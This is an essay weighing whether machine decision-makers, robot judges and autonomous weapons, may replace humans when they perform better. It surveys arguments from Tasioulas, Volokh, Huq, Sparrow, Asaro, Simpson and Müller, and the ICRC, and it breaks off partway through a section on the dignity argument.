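# When Better Outcomes Justify Removing the Human Decision-Maker: Robot Judges and Autonomous Weapons

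## What is gained and what is lost when a machine decides

Courts and armies already use software to help people decide whom to punish and whom to attack. A robot judge would issue the binding decision itself, and an autonomous weapon selects and attacks its target without a person choosing it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether it would be right to hand over such decisions if machines made them better than people do. The dispute is partly about how well the machines perform, and partly about whether a human decision matters in its own right and, if it does, how much better a machine would have to be to make up for losing it.

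In two hypothetical cases, a machine decides correctly, so its performance is not at issue. In the first, a court's software sentences a burglar to fourteen months in prison, and no judge has read the file. The sentence is correct because it fits the law and the facts, and a careful judge with unlimited time would find no reason to change it. In the second, a commander at war activates a weapon and leaves it running, and some hours later it detects and kills an enemy soldier. This decision is also correct, as far as killing in war can be. The soldier was a lawful target who was not trying to surrender, and no civilian was near.

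The burglar can't object that the sentence is too long or that somebody else got less for the same crime, and the soldier's family can't object that the weapon mistook him for someone else. If they have a complaint, it must be that no human being made the decision. In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher John Tasioulas considers whether this complaint is only "nostalgia masquerading as an ethical qualm". He thinks it is more than that, because nobody who could take responsibility has weighed the burglar's liberty or the soldier's life.

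### Functionality and inherent significance

Tasioulas separates how well a machine does a task from what it means to give the task to a machine at all. He calls the first functionality. A functional system achieves a worthwhile goal reliably, without undue cost and without breaking any moral norm as it operates. Even an accurate sentencing tool would therefore fall short if it ran on data gathered in breach of people's privacy, or if its mistakes fell mainly on one race. Tasioulas gives the example of COMPAS, a risk-assessment program that some American courts have used in sentencing, which wrongly rated black offenders as high risk twice as often as white offenders. This is a serious objection to COMPAS, but using a better machine would remove it.

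How well a machine needs to perform depends on the stakes. A cleaning robot can be somewhat worse than a human cleaner and still be worth having, but a sentencing system should perhaps be significantly better than the judges it replaces. The standard also depends on whether we compare the machine with what humans could achieve in principle or with what they are likely to achieve in practice. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites court backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. For somebody in one of those queues, the realistic alternative to a robot judge may be years without any judgment, so a machine rather worse than a good judge could still be an improvement.

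Tasioulas uses the term "inherent significance" for what matters about giving a task to a machine instead of a human, even when the machine performs it well. Handing over the task removes the "human factor," which is a human being's involvement in making a decision, considered apart from how good the decision is.

Losing the human factor can be a benefit. An elderly person who needs help with bathing may find a robot carer less embarrassing than a human one because no other person is in the room. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, make a related case about government. They start from theories on which people are free and equal when nobody dominates or ranks above them, and argue that automated systems serve that ideal by removing the need for officials' discretion. One could object that embarrassment is a result like any other, so the bathing example belongs under functionality.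 Tasioulas concedes that the boundaries between his headings are not always sharp, which seems right here, but the example still shows that taking people out of a process is not necessarily a loss.

His other example points the opposite way. Automated systems reject some long-term unemployed people for months or years, and a human may never read any of their applications. Even assuming that the software is as effective, efficient and fair as the average human recruiter, Tasioulas finds the process cold, alienating and potentially disrespectful, though he admits that the worry is hard to pin down. He quotes newspaper interviews with job seekers, including a plumber in his forties who found it "a bit dehumanising" never to get through to an employer. Some recruitment services delay their rejection emails, presumably so that applicants will think a person spent time on their applications.

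The delay would be pointless if applicants didn't care whether a person had looked at their applications. That is some evidence that people want human attention, but weaker evidence that they are owed it. Real applicants can't know that the software is as good as a recruiter, so some of their resentment may come from suspecting that it judged them badly, which is again a concern about functionality.

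### Who counts as the decision-maker

A robot judge is an automated system whose output is itself the binding legal decision. COMPAS only advises a human judge, so it is not a robot judge, however closely a court follows its scores. The step from advising to deciding may be small, though. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2019) calls this step the AI Promotion. He argues that if software keeps writing draft opinions that persuade judges to adopt them, it would make sense to let the software decide, much as a firm promotes an associate whose judgment it has come to trust.

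An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon's sensor readings trigger an attack when they match a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

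The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do the rapid-firing guns that protect ships from incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked, and software that recommends targets to an officer.

Between a human who makes every decision and a machine that nobody watches there are several arrangements, and they differ in what they preserve.

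| What the human does | In a court | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Makes each decision | A judge reads a risk score, then passes sentence | A soldier fires at a target that software has flagged |
| Supervises and can stop the machine | An official can halt a sentence before it takes effect | An operator watches a defensive gun and can cancel its attack |
| Hears appeals | A human court reconsiders the machine's sentence | Nothing equivalent for the person killed |
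| Only sets the rules | Legislators write the law and the machine applies it | A commander activates the weapon and leaves it |

When a human makes each decision, the machine only advises. All the other arrangements involve a robot judge or an autonomous weapon. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines an almost pure form of rule-setting. In a new republic in 2030, human legislators write the laws, and a state-run language model called "Judge.AI" applies them to the facts.

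Courts and battlefields differ most in whether a decision can be appealed. On appeal, a human court can shorten the burglar's sentence and tell him why. An inquiry into the soldier's death can't give him a hearing, though it may help others.

Human supervision of a weapon is hard to classify. Military writers speak of a human "in the loop", who must act before the weapon will work, "on the loop", who can step in, or "out of the loop". *Warfare* (2026), a handbook entry on lethal autonomous weapons, applies these labels to a sentry gun. A commander can switch the gun off, which looks like supervision, but while it is on it selects and attacks targets by itself. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop, along with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, because people are so much worse than the machine at monitoring and reacting. The classification therefore depends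 on what the human can do in the time available. If an operator has only half a second to press a stop button, their role is in effect limited to setting the rules the weapon follows.

### Reasons and constraints

Even if the burglar has a genuine complaint, it doesn't follow that the court should have given him a human judge. A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. An all-things-considered judgement is the verdict after weighing every relevant reason. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason outweighs the other, one may tell it but doesn't have to.

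A reason still counts when stronger reasons outweigh it. A court might conclude that a large fall in wrongful sentences justifies using software, but a burglar sentenced by it would still be right that he has lost something.

*Deontology*, a handbook chapter on the family of moral theories built around constraints, defines them as restrictions that may require a person not to bring about the most good, and that do not stem from special relationships such as friendship. The prohibitions on torture and on killing the innocent are the usual examples. Constraints apply to each person's own actions, so an absolute constraint against killing the innocent forbids killing one innocent person even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing two. If there were an absolute constraint against letting a machine decide to kill, an army could not justify its autonomous weapons by the wrongful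 deaths they prevent.

Kant treated some constraints as absolute, holding that it would be wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. Some other philosophers think the prospect of catastrophe can override a constraint. On this threshold view, a constraint holds until the good at stake passes some high level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives an example: it is presumably wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but presumably permissible to do so to save a billion.

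It can be hard to tell a constraint with a threshold from a very heavy pro tanto reason by such verdicts alone, and the encyclopedia describes the example as a case of weighing. The difference may lie in how the smaller gains count. If the reasons are weighed against each other, a gain of two lives is a reason to kill, but it is outweighed. Some philosophers hold instead that a reason such as "this would take an innocent life" silences competing reasons, so that a gain of two lives is no reason to kill at all.

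One reason to keep a human involved is that it may lead to better results. A judge may catch an absurd outcome that the software's designers failed to foresee, and a soldier may notice a white flag. Tasioulas adds that people who stop deciding cases may lose the skill they need to scrutinise the machines. All of these considerations depend on the facts. If a machine turns out to notice white flags more reliably than soldiers do, that is a reason to use the machine.

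The other ground for keeping a human decision-maker is that human involvement matters in itself, whatever its results. Tasioulas compares this to choosing a life partner, which people have reason to do themselves even if a wise parent or a government data analyst would choose better. The comparison shows that how a decision is made can matter as well as what is decided. But it gives less support for having a human sentence the burglar, because he doesn't choose his own sentence whether the judge is a human or a machine. A separate argument is needed to show why *someone else's* humanity should matter to him.

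### The three positions

On one view, people have a claim to the better decision, whether it comes from a human or a machine, but no separate claim to a human one. Volokh, whose maxim is "Consider the Output, Not the Method," would in principle accept software as a judge if it could regularly write more persuasive opinions than human judges and its makers could secure it against hacking.

Another view is that humans must make some decisions, even if machines would produce better outcomes. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) applies this view to courts. It rejects bargains in which vulnerable people give up basic rights for automated justice, even if a utilitarian calculation would count them as better off. On weapons, Tasioulas cites a UNESCO report that treats letting a machine decide to kill as an affront to human dignity.

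The remaining view is Tasioulas's own: human involvement has a value of its own, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

How well machines decide is central to Volokh's view but irrelevant to someone who holds an absolute constraint. The findings on courts so far are mixed. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on human judges with a language model, which followed the law more accurately than the judges had. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports a simulation in which an algorithm's bail recommendations could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or incarceration by up to 41.9%. It also reports a comparison in which a risk tool's recommendations were wrong more often than human judges' decisions. Less is known about weapons. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians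 and almost always with a supervisor. That use provides little evidence of how well a machine would distinguish fighters from civilians.

The model in *Judge AI* followed precedent strictly, as a group of law students did, and most people would agree that those students were not qualified to be judges. Whether the model made fewer errors than the judges is not a purely factual question, because the answer depends on whether a judge who departs from precedent for a sympathetic party has made a mistake.

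Better data would not settle two disagreements about values. The first is whether anything is missing when a machine's results are as good as a human's. Unlike proponents of the other two views, Volokh thinks nothing is, because he does not object to a sound opinion on the basis of how it was produced. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good human judge would decide, because it would base its predictions on correlations among features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. The second disagreement, among those who think something is missing, is whether any gain could make up for it. Those who think one could must still say how large it must be, and the answer may differ between a burglar's fourteen-month sentence and a soldier's life.

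## The view that people are owed the better decision, whoever makes it

The better-decision argument is the view that people are owed the better decision, and not a human one as such. Its main attraction is that when the state exposes someone to a greater risk of a bad decision, its officials ought to be able to tell him what he gets in return. Suppose the burglar could be sentenced by the court's software or by a judge who more often passes sentences that are too long. He could choose the judge and accept a greater risk of spending months in prison that he doesn't deserve, but if the state chooses the judge for him, it imposes that risk on him.

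*Can judging be automated?* (Axios, 2018) reports a lecture in which Volokh argued that if machines do better, it is hard to justify preferring human judges who demonstrably turn out "a worse work product". He compares judging with medicine, where he thinks people should use a computer that diagnoses illness reliably enough, whether or not they would call it intelligent. The comparison is open to question, because a diagnosis reports a fact about the patient, while a sentence is something the court does to the burglar. It works only if the burglar can demand nothing from a court beyond the sentence and the reasons given for it.

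### Volokh's blind test

Volokh proposes deciding whether a machine is good enough with a contest he calls the Modified John Henry Test, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and perhaps ten average performers in some field carry out the same tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing who produced which. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. The performers are drawn from the kind of people the program would replace, so a program being considered for the Supreme Court would compete with experienced appellate judges rather than ordinary trial judges.

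For legal opinions, the panel would consist of people such as retired judges, who would grade each opinion by whether it persuaded them. Volokh avoids asking which opinion is correct, because experts disagree about that and a single expert may find several answers defensible, but evaluators can still say whether they were persuaded. The opinion has to convince them that its result is right, not just impress them, since lawyers often admire arguments they reject.

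The machine would decide by the same standard. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive the panel would find each opinion, and adopt the result whose opinion scored highest.

Findings of fact need a different test, since a persuasive account of who lied may be false. Here the contestants would study recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. The machine would have to find the truth as often as experienced judges do.

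Grading by persuasion could pass a machine that writes so well that the panel would have accepted its opinion whichever way it had ruled. Passing would then show that the machine argues well, but reveal little about who should have won. Volokh argues that retired judges can guard against manipulation because they have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. A better safeguard might be to show the panel the machine's best opinion for each side, which his design would produce anyway.

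Other critics doubt that a machine can judge at all. The legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen argue that judging requires following rules, and that a machine can't follow them because it isn't committed to them and doesn't take part in the social life that gives them meaning. Tasioulas describes this as the difference between complying with rules, which means being guided by them, and merely conforming to them. Volokh thinks conformity is enough. He imagines Judge Hal, a program that applies the rules of law step by step, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If the panel found Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, Volokh would prefer Robby.

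He treats personal qualities the same way. A machine can't be compassionate, but the panel could ask which contestant's decisions were the most compassionate, and a machine might win. He values a human judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and efficient results.

Sincerity is a harder problem. The reasons in the machine's opinion need not be what produced the result, which may have come from calculations that nobody can interpret. Volokh replies that human judges often can't tell why they reached a conclusion either, and that they too compose explanations afterwards. That may well be true of many judges. But a judge who knows her reasons and states them honestly can tell a burglar why he got fourteen months, while the machine would give him only the best available defence of that sentence.

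Volokh accepts some limits on robot judges. They would require constitutional change in the United States, and the public's refusal to regard them as legitimate might be reason enough to reject them, even if that refusal was irrational. Businesses could try them first in arbitration, by consent. If people wanted humans to settle the most divisive constitutional questions, such as abortion, an all-human council could review those cases. None of these concessions entitles an individual litigant to a human judge.

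### Susskind on what clients want

Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the legal profession, argues from the interests of the people who use lawyers and courts. In a British Academy paper quoted in Legal Futures' *Susskind*, he writes: "litigants don't want courts. They want their disputes resolved fairly and with finality". He thinks professionals who insist that clients will always need a human adviser confuse means with ends.

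Susskind calls it the "AI fallacy" to assume that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it. His example is the courtroom advocate, who may take comfort that no robot can deliver a great closing speech. But if the parties to a dispute submit their arguments and receive the decision online, nobody needs a closing speech, and the process reaches a binding decision without the advocate's skill.

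Susskind has been more cautious about replacing judges. In an interview for ABA Journal's *Online courts, the future of justice and being bold in 2020*, he described "online judging" as a system in which human judges still decide cases. In a 2020 lecture reported in Legal Futures' *Susskind advocates role of AI in transforming courts*, he went further and allowed for automated decisions, with judges kept for the cases that really need them. The reviewer in Law Society of Scotland's *Review of Online Courts and the Future of Justice (Susskind)* found him more reticent about criminal cases.

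That caution fits the limits of his argument. A company chasing an unpaid invoice is something like a customer of the court and may want only a fair and final result, but the burglar is not a customer. Even for customers, the argument depends on what they prefer, so if some of them want a person to hear their case, that hearing is part of the outcome they want. The legal academic John Flood objected that trusted advisers offer interpretations and unexpected ideas as well as outcomes. This is a fair point about lawyers, but it is a weaker objection to robot judges because people don't go to a judge for advice.

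### Huq's four grounds for a human decision

Volokh and Susskind leave their opponents to explain what a human decision-maker adds. The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes through the possible explanations himself in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). European data-protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". People design and train every such system, so Huq takes the right to require human judgment after the machine has dealt with the particular case. He considers four grounds for this right and finds none sufficient.

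**Accuracy.** If people made fewer errors than machines, accuracy could be a reason to demand a human decision. American courts, however, treat accuracy as a property of a whole system, so a defendant is entitled to a procedure that keeps errors acceptably rare, not to a correct result in every case. Huq thinks machines often do better by this measure on tasks that both can perform. He cites an estimate that letting an algorithm decide whom to release after arrest for domestic violence could cut the share of repeat offenders among those released from 20% to 10%. If a machine's errors fall mainly on one race, that is a serious problem of equality, but going back to humans who make more errors does not solve it. This reply depends on the evidence, and accuracy would still be a reason to demand a human decision for any task that people did better.

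**The interests of the person affected.** People may value taking part in a decision even when their participation doesn't change it. Huq answers that the criminal process already baffles many defendants as much as an algorithm would. He also denies that human attention is always respectful. A welfare claimant may have to watch a powerful stranger assess her failings in a few minutes, perhaps with dislike, and she might find a machine less humiliating. Huq suspects that any remaining wish to deal with a human being is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. Some people may want a human because they hope for mercy, but by definition nobody has a right to mercy.

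In a footnote, Huq admits that he may have no complete response to one version of the claim, namely that the state's legitimacy depends on citizens personally taking part in legal processes. He says only that he doesn't find it compelling. This is a significant gap, because someone can hold that view without thinking that hearings are pleasant or improve accuracy.

People also want to give reasons that could change the result. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until a conscientious official looked into it. Huq argues that a right to human review could cause more errors than it corrected, even though cases like Taylor's seem to call for one. Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, and the people who appeal may be those with money and education rather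 than those with good cases. He points to the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple non-machine algorithm that the Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and in some districts almost doubled.

Huq would rather repair the system, which would help everyone with a faulty record. He adds that an error doesn't by itself show that the state wronged Taylor, since even a good system makes errors. He seems right about the original decision. But once Taylor has shown an agency that its record is false, the agency surely has to correct it, however good its system is overall. It is less clear that a human must make the correction.

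Some people object to machine decisions because they think the state should act on reasons and treat people as individuals. Huq points out that officials often give no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Machine decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the system's purpose and data. Machines also don't necessarily treat people less individually, because programmers can give them detailed information about a person, and human judges generalise too.

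He makes a partial concession about guilt, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop displays a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is in another room, infers from the odds that the screen is blue, while a friend believes it because she is looking at it. If the screen changed, only the friend's belief would change. Convicting people on odds alone is like relying on the owner's belief, and it doesn't deter crime, because staying innocent doesn't improve a person's odds. Statistics may therefore be good for predicting who will reoffend but bad for finding out who committed a burglary.

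Huq says that deterrence is the state's interest, not the defendant's, so it gives the defendant no ground for complaint. But a defendant convicted on statistical evidence can complain on his own behalf that he would have been convicted even if he were innocent. He would have the same complaint against a human judge who relied on the same statistics, though, so it doesn't support a right to a human decision.

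**Effects on society.** Human decision-makers slow the state down, and they may prevent blind trust in software, check the power of those who hold the data, and keep the law developing. Huq takes these benefits seriously, and even suggests there might be an obligation to keep a human involved in the use of lethal drones if that restrained their use without seriously harming the war effort. But the benefits go to the public, and an individual right that only some people exercise is an unreliable way to secure them. He thinks regular audits, for example, may protect better against complacency.

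Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. Such a decision rests on sound data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. The right would apply only where he considers machines suitable, which is for frequent decisions with plenty of past data, such as welfare claims and predictions of reoffending. He excludes decisions with an ethical component. How long the burglar deserves to spend in prison is an ethical question, so Huq does not endorse the robot judge that sentences him. However, his reason is that machines can't handle such questions. He was writing before language models could produce reasoned legal judgments, and if they came to handle the ethical part well, his four replies would give no reason to exclude them.

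Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, restates Huq's conclusion more broadly in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). On his reading, people should insist on better decisions "whether by humans or by machines". He observes that many people already like processes with no human in them. eBay has an automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, and customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Coglianese thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. If the better-decision argument is sound, they would be entitled to demand it, because a court that kept its human judges after a machine had clearly surpassed them would give defendants less than it owed them.

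### Autonomous weapons and wrongful deaths

In war, the better decision is the one that spares people who are not lawful targets. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians or prisoners out of fear, or to avenge their friends. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine would have neither motive and would not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it could come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, say he considers using such weapons justified so long as fewer people would die than with human soldiers. They note that another scientist, Noel Sharkey, disputes his prediction. A machine that feels no fear may still kill wrongfully because it fails to recognise a surrender.

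The philosopher Erich Riesen argues more narrowly against banning the development of autonomous weapons. An army that risks only machines could use non-lethal force where soldiers would have to shoot to save themselves. If this is a real possibility, a ban would prevent anyone from finding out whether it works. His argument supports doing the research, but leaves open whether any particular weapon is fit for use.

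Robert Sparrow's objection would apply even if Arkin's prediction came true. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot had done this, he would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should stand trial for the machine's act, and he rejects all three candidates:

- The designers built a system that learns from experience, so they could neither predict nor control what it did.
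- The commander gave it a mission but did not choose this attack, much as an officer is not responsible for a subordinate who disobeys orders.
- The machine can't suffer punishment. A machine that could would probably be a moral agent whose life mattered, and then sending it to war instead of a soldier would bring no moral gain.

Sparrow argues that an army fights justly only if somebody can be held responsible for each killing, so it must not use a weapon that will regularly kill with nobody responsible. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act on their own but are not competent enough to be blamed.

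Simpson and Müller use this comparison against him. When the Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings that followed. Anyone who gives a weapon to a person not competent to use it is at least negligent, and is responsible for the results. Commanders and politicians who deploy an unreliable machine are likewise responsible for the people it wrongly kills.

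Even a carefully built and carefully used machine would cause some deaths. Simpson and Müller compare these to failures in ordinary engineering. A society decides how reliable a bridge must be by weighing the cost of making it stronger against the danger of collapse, and they call the required reliability its "tolerance level". The builder is to blame if the bridge falls because he put too much sand in the concrete, but nobody is to blame if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood and making it strong enough to survive would have wasted resources needed elsewhere. They argue that a weapon could likewise meet a properly demanding standard and still kill a civilian without anyone being to blame. The makers might still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect.

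Simpson and Müller therefore agree with Sparrow that some deaths might be nobody's fault, but deny that this rules the weapons out. They judge the weapons by whether the risk is fairly distributed. When a country sends machines to war, its own soldiers become safer while civilians on the other side face a new danger. Simpson and Müller accept that fewer deaths in total would not justify this danger to those civilians. To show when imposing such a risk is acceptable, they use a series of imaginary policies, each affecting 20 million people. The first two are borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman.

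| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times less safe than if nobody had acted. Those people could reasonably object that others' safety doesn't justify the extra danger to them. Policy G is also unequal, but everyone under it is safer than before. Policy H would be fairer than G because it saves as many lives and shares the remaining risk equally. However, Simpson and Müller think nothing like H is available in war, since the machines remove all the risk for one side's soldiers and only some of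 it for the other side's civilians.

They conclude that autonomous weapons must expose civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that this risk must be as low as the technology allows. Arkin compares total deaths, while they require a policy that can be justified to each person who bears the risk. A weapon that saved many soldiers but killed slightly more civilians might pass his test but would fail theirs.

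Their conditions may be harder to meet than they suggest. They think weapons could feasibly patrol areas of Syria held by Islamic State and attack only pick-up trucks with heavy guns mounted on the back. Even if such weapons made civilians safer on average, a farmer whose truck carried something that looked like a gun might be in more danger than before. For him the policy would resemble F. To show that the weapon was fair, an army would need to know the risk to different groups of civilians, not just the overall casualty rate.

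Simpson and Müller do not claim to have shown that autonomous weapons are permissible all things considered. They mention, for instance, that armies with such weapons might go to war too readily. In their argument about risk, they also say little about the enemy soldier whom the weapon correctly identified, because they assume that a lawful target has no complaint about being killed. If he has a complaint about being killed *by a machine*, it concerns respect. They reply that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention. Soldiers no longer think artillery a dishonourable way to kill, and people may become equally used to robots. But people can also get used to treatment that really is disrespectful, so a change in attitudes wouldn't settle whether the objection was sound.

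### What human failings show

Much of the better-decision argument is that humans fail too. Judges rationalise, officials give no reasons, and brief hearings humiliate people. These are good replies to anyone who thinks a human decision guarantees explanation or respect, and they make it hard to defend a general right to a human decision, which Huq argued against. But they don't show that only the quality of the decision matters.

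Tasioulas opens his chapter on the rule of law with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that helps to show why. Plato describes slave-doctors who rush between patients, prescribing without explanation, and a free-born doctor who learns from his patients and treats them only with their consent. Both kinds of doctor are human, so having a human doctor doesn't guarantee respectful treatment. But the free-born doctor's way of working still has value, and the slave-doctors' failings show what their patients are missing. Similarly, if an overworked judge disposes of the burglar's case in two minutes without listening to him, one could conclude either that the burglar loses nothing by facing a machine or that the court was already failing him.

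Volokh's test can't show which of these conclusions is right. The evaluators don't know which opinions a machine wrote, so they can't count the lack of a human judge against those opinions. That is a sensible way to keep out prejudice if the lack of a human doesn't matter, but it leaves out something relevant if it does. A blind comparison can establish that two opinions are equally good, but not whether the burglar is owed anything besides a good opinion.

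Coglianese's version faces a related problem, even if everyone agreed on which sentences were better. He follows Huq in counting due process as part of a good decision. A defender of human judges can then reply that a hearing before a person is part of due process, so the human decision is better in one respect. To rule this out, supporters of the better-decision argument have to limit "better" to qualities that a machine's decision could also have. Examples of bad human decisions don't justify that limit, so it needs a separate defence.

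The examples do show that the stakes depend on the hearing a machine would replace. A defendant who would otherwise have a long hearing before an attentive judge may lose a great deal. One who would have had only two minutes with a judge who had not read the file loses much less, and may be better off with the machine.

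## The view that some decisions must be human whatever the gain

Several philosophers accept that judges get tired and soldiers panic, and still hold that certain decisions must be human. They think a court or an army has to meet this condition before the accuracy of its decisions matters. Following this view could mean that some people die or go to prison who would have been spared if a machine had decided.

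### Authority that nobody can hand to a machine

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) separates whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from whether it should make them at all. He wants a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons, and he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sparrow and two others.

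Asaro's argument starts from the way an army delegates the authority to use force, from the commander-in-chief to a general and so on down to a private. At every step, the person who receives the authority can also bear responsibility for using it, and the person who delegates it keeps a duty to supervise. A machine can't bear responsibility, so Asaro concludes that nobody can delegate this authority to one, and that a commander who lets a weapon choose its own targets has abandoned a duty. Sparrow makes the related objection that nobody could stand trial for a machine's crimes, but Asaro's argument also covers lawful killings.

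Asaro also thinks that the laws of war require judgment that a sorting rule can't replace. A civilian loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in the fighting. Under ICRC guidance, this means the civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. To apply these tests, a soldier has to work out what somebody is trying to do and why. Proportionality is harder still, because a commander must weigh civilian lives against a military advantage. Asaro holds that these values aren't fixed in advance and that people partly set them when they judge. If he is right, nobody could measure a machine's accuracy at proportionality without first asking people to judge the same cases.

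Asaro makes the same claim about courts. He describes due process as the right to question a rule and how a court applies it, and to appeal to another human being's understanding. He says there is "no measure of performance" at which a machine should replace the human. Some of his supporting claims are out of date. In 2012 he knew of no computer system that could draw insight from conflicting views of a case, but language models now routinely argue both sides of one. Better software could not refute his main claim, though, which is that human judgment is part of what justice *is*. The weakness of this claim is that it is close to a definition. A sceptic can accept that the burglar's correct sentence isn't justice in Asaro's sense and still ask what the burglar is missing.

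If a machine outperformed people, Asaro would use it as an adviser. He thinks a soldier with a device that distinguishes fighters from civilians better than he can should consult it and then decide. He adds that remotely operated weapons already spare soldiers much of the fear that leads to mistakes. Leaving the decision to the soldier would capture much of the gain but not all of it, because he may wrongly overrule good advice or act on it too late, and someone may die who would have lived had the machine decided.

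Asaro holds that the person deciding needs training, information, time to deliberate and accountability for the result. He writes that someone who presses a button to approve each target on a scrolling list "may be no better than an automaton". His principle therefore rules out many arrangements in which a human is nominally in charge.

### Respect between enemies

In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow (2016) concedes more than Asaro does. He accepts that autonomous weapons might become more reliable than people at distinguishing lawful from unlawful targets where few civilians are present, as in submarine warfare or air combat. His deeper objection is on behalf of the enemy soldier.

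Sparrow's argument draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that the rules of war rest on a relationship between persons that survives even in combat. On Nagel's view, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him "as a subject", so that he could recognise himself as the one it was meant for, and killing can meet this condition. A soldier who holds his fire because a man has surrendered acknowledges that the man has a claim on him, and a soldier who fires can at least have considered whether there was such a claim. Sparrow suggests that when an autonomous weapon picks the target, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die, so the relationship is missing.

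In this form the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. Sparrow recognises that the robot may just be the means by which an officer kills. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and someone who lays a mine can't know who will step on it. If these people can stand in the right relationship to their victims, so can the officer who activates an autonomous weapon. Sparrow points out that this comparison might make people less comfortable with missiles and mines rather than more comfortable with robots. He also thinks that the more a weapon's supporters praise its ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to treat the weapon as a tool that merely transmits an officer's intentions. But he accepts that some weapons now in development will probably have no agency.

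Sparrow's case against those weapons relies on what the killing expresses. Mutilating a corpse can't hurt the dead soldier, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. Convention partly determines which acts show contempt, but the duty not to show it is more fundamental. Sparrow believes most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin, and he thinks this shared understanding is enough to justify a ban. He admits that relying on convention makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics of the weapons might prefer. Simpson and Müller also say that respect is partly conventional, but they expect the conventions to change.

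If the argument depends on convention, opinion polls are relevant evidence. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) cites an Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, in which 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. Opposition ran from 69% in Russia to 31% in India, a wide range for a supposedly shared understanding. Many respondents may also have opposed the weapons because they expected them to make mistakes, which is a different objection. A survey of the American public and of staff at the Dutch defence ministry is more useful because it compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that produced the same consequences. Lack of respect for human dignity was still one of the main objections. So the feeling Sparrow describes seems to exist apart from worries about accuracy, though it is less clear that it is universal enough to support a law for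 everyone.

### The dignity argument

The ICRC's report, which followed a 2017 meeting of experts, focuses mostly on objections that better technology would not remove. One is the dignity argument, that letting a machine decide to kill a person fails to respect that person even if the decision is correct. The ICRC says that how people die matters as well as whether they die, and that this includes how the decision to kill them is made. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, told a meeting of states in 2016 that people targeted by machines "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". On this argument, an army may let a machine carry out a killing but not make the decision to kill.

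According to the report, the user of an autonomous weapon approves only a general type of target and never decides to attack a particular vehicle at a particular place and time. A person who sees an enemy soldier can still choose not to fire, perhaps for reasons unrelated to whether the soldier is a lawful target, whereas the machine fires when its sensors detect a match for the approved type.

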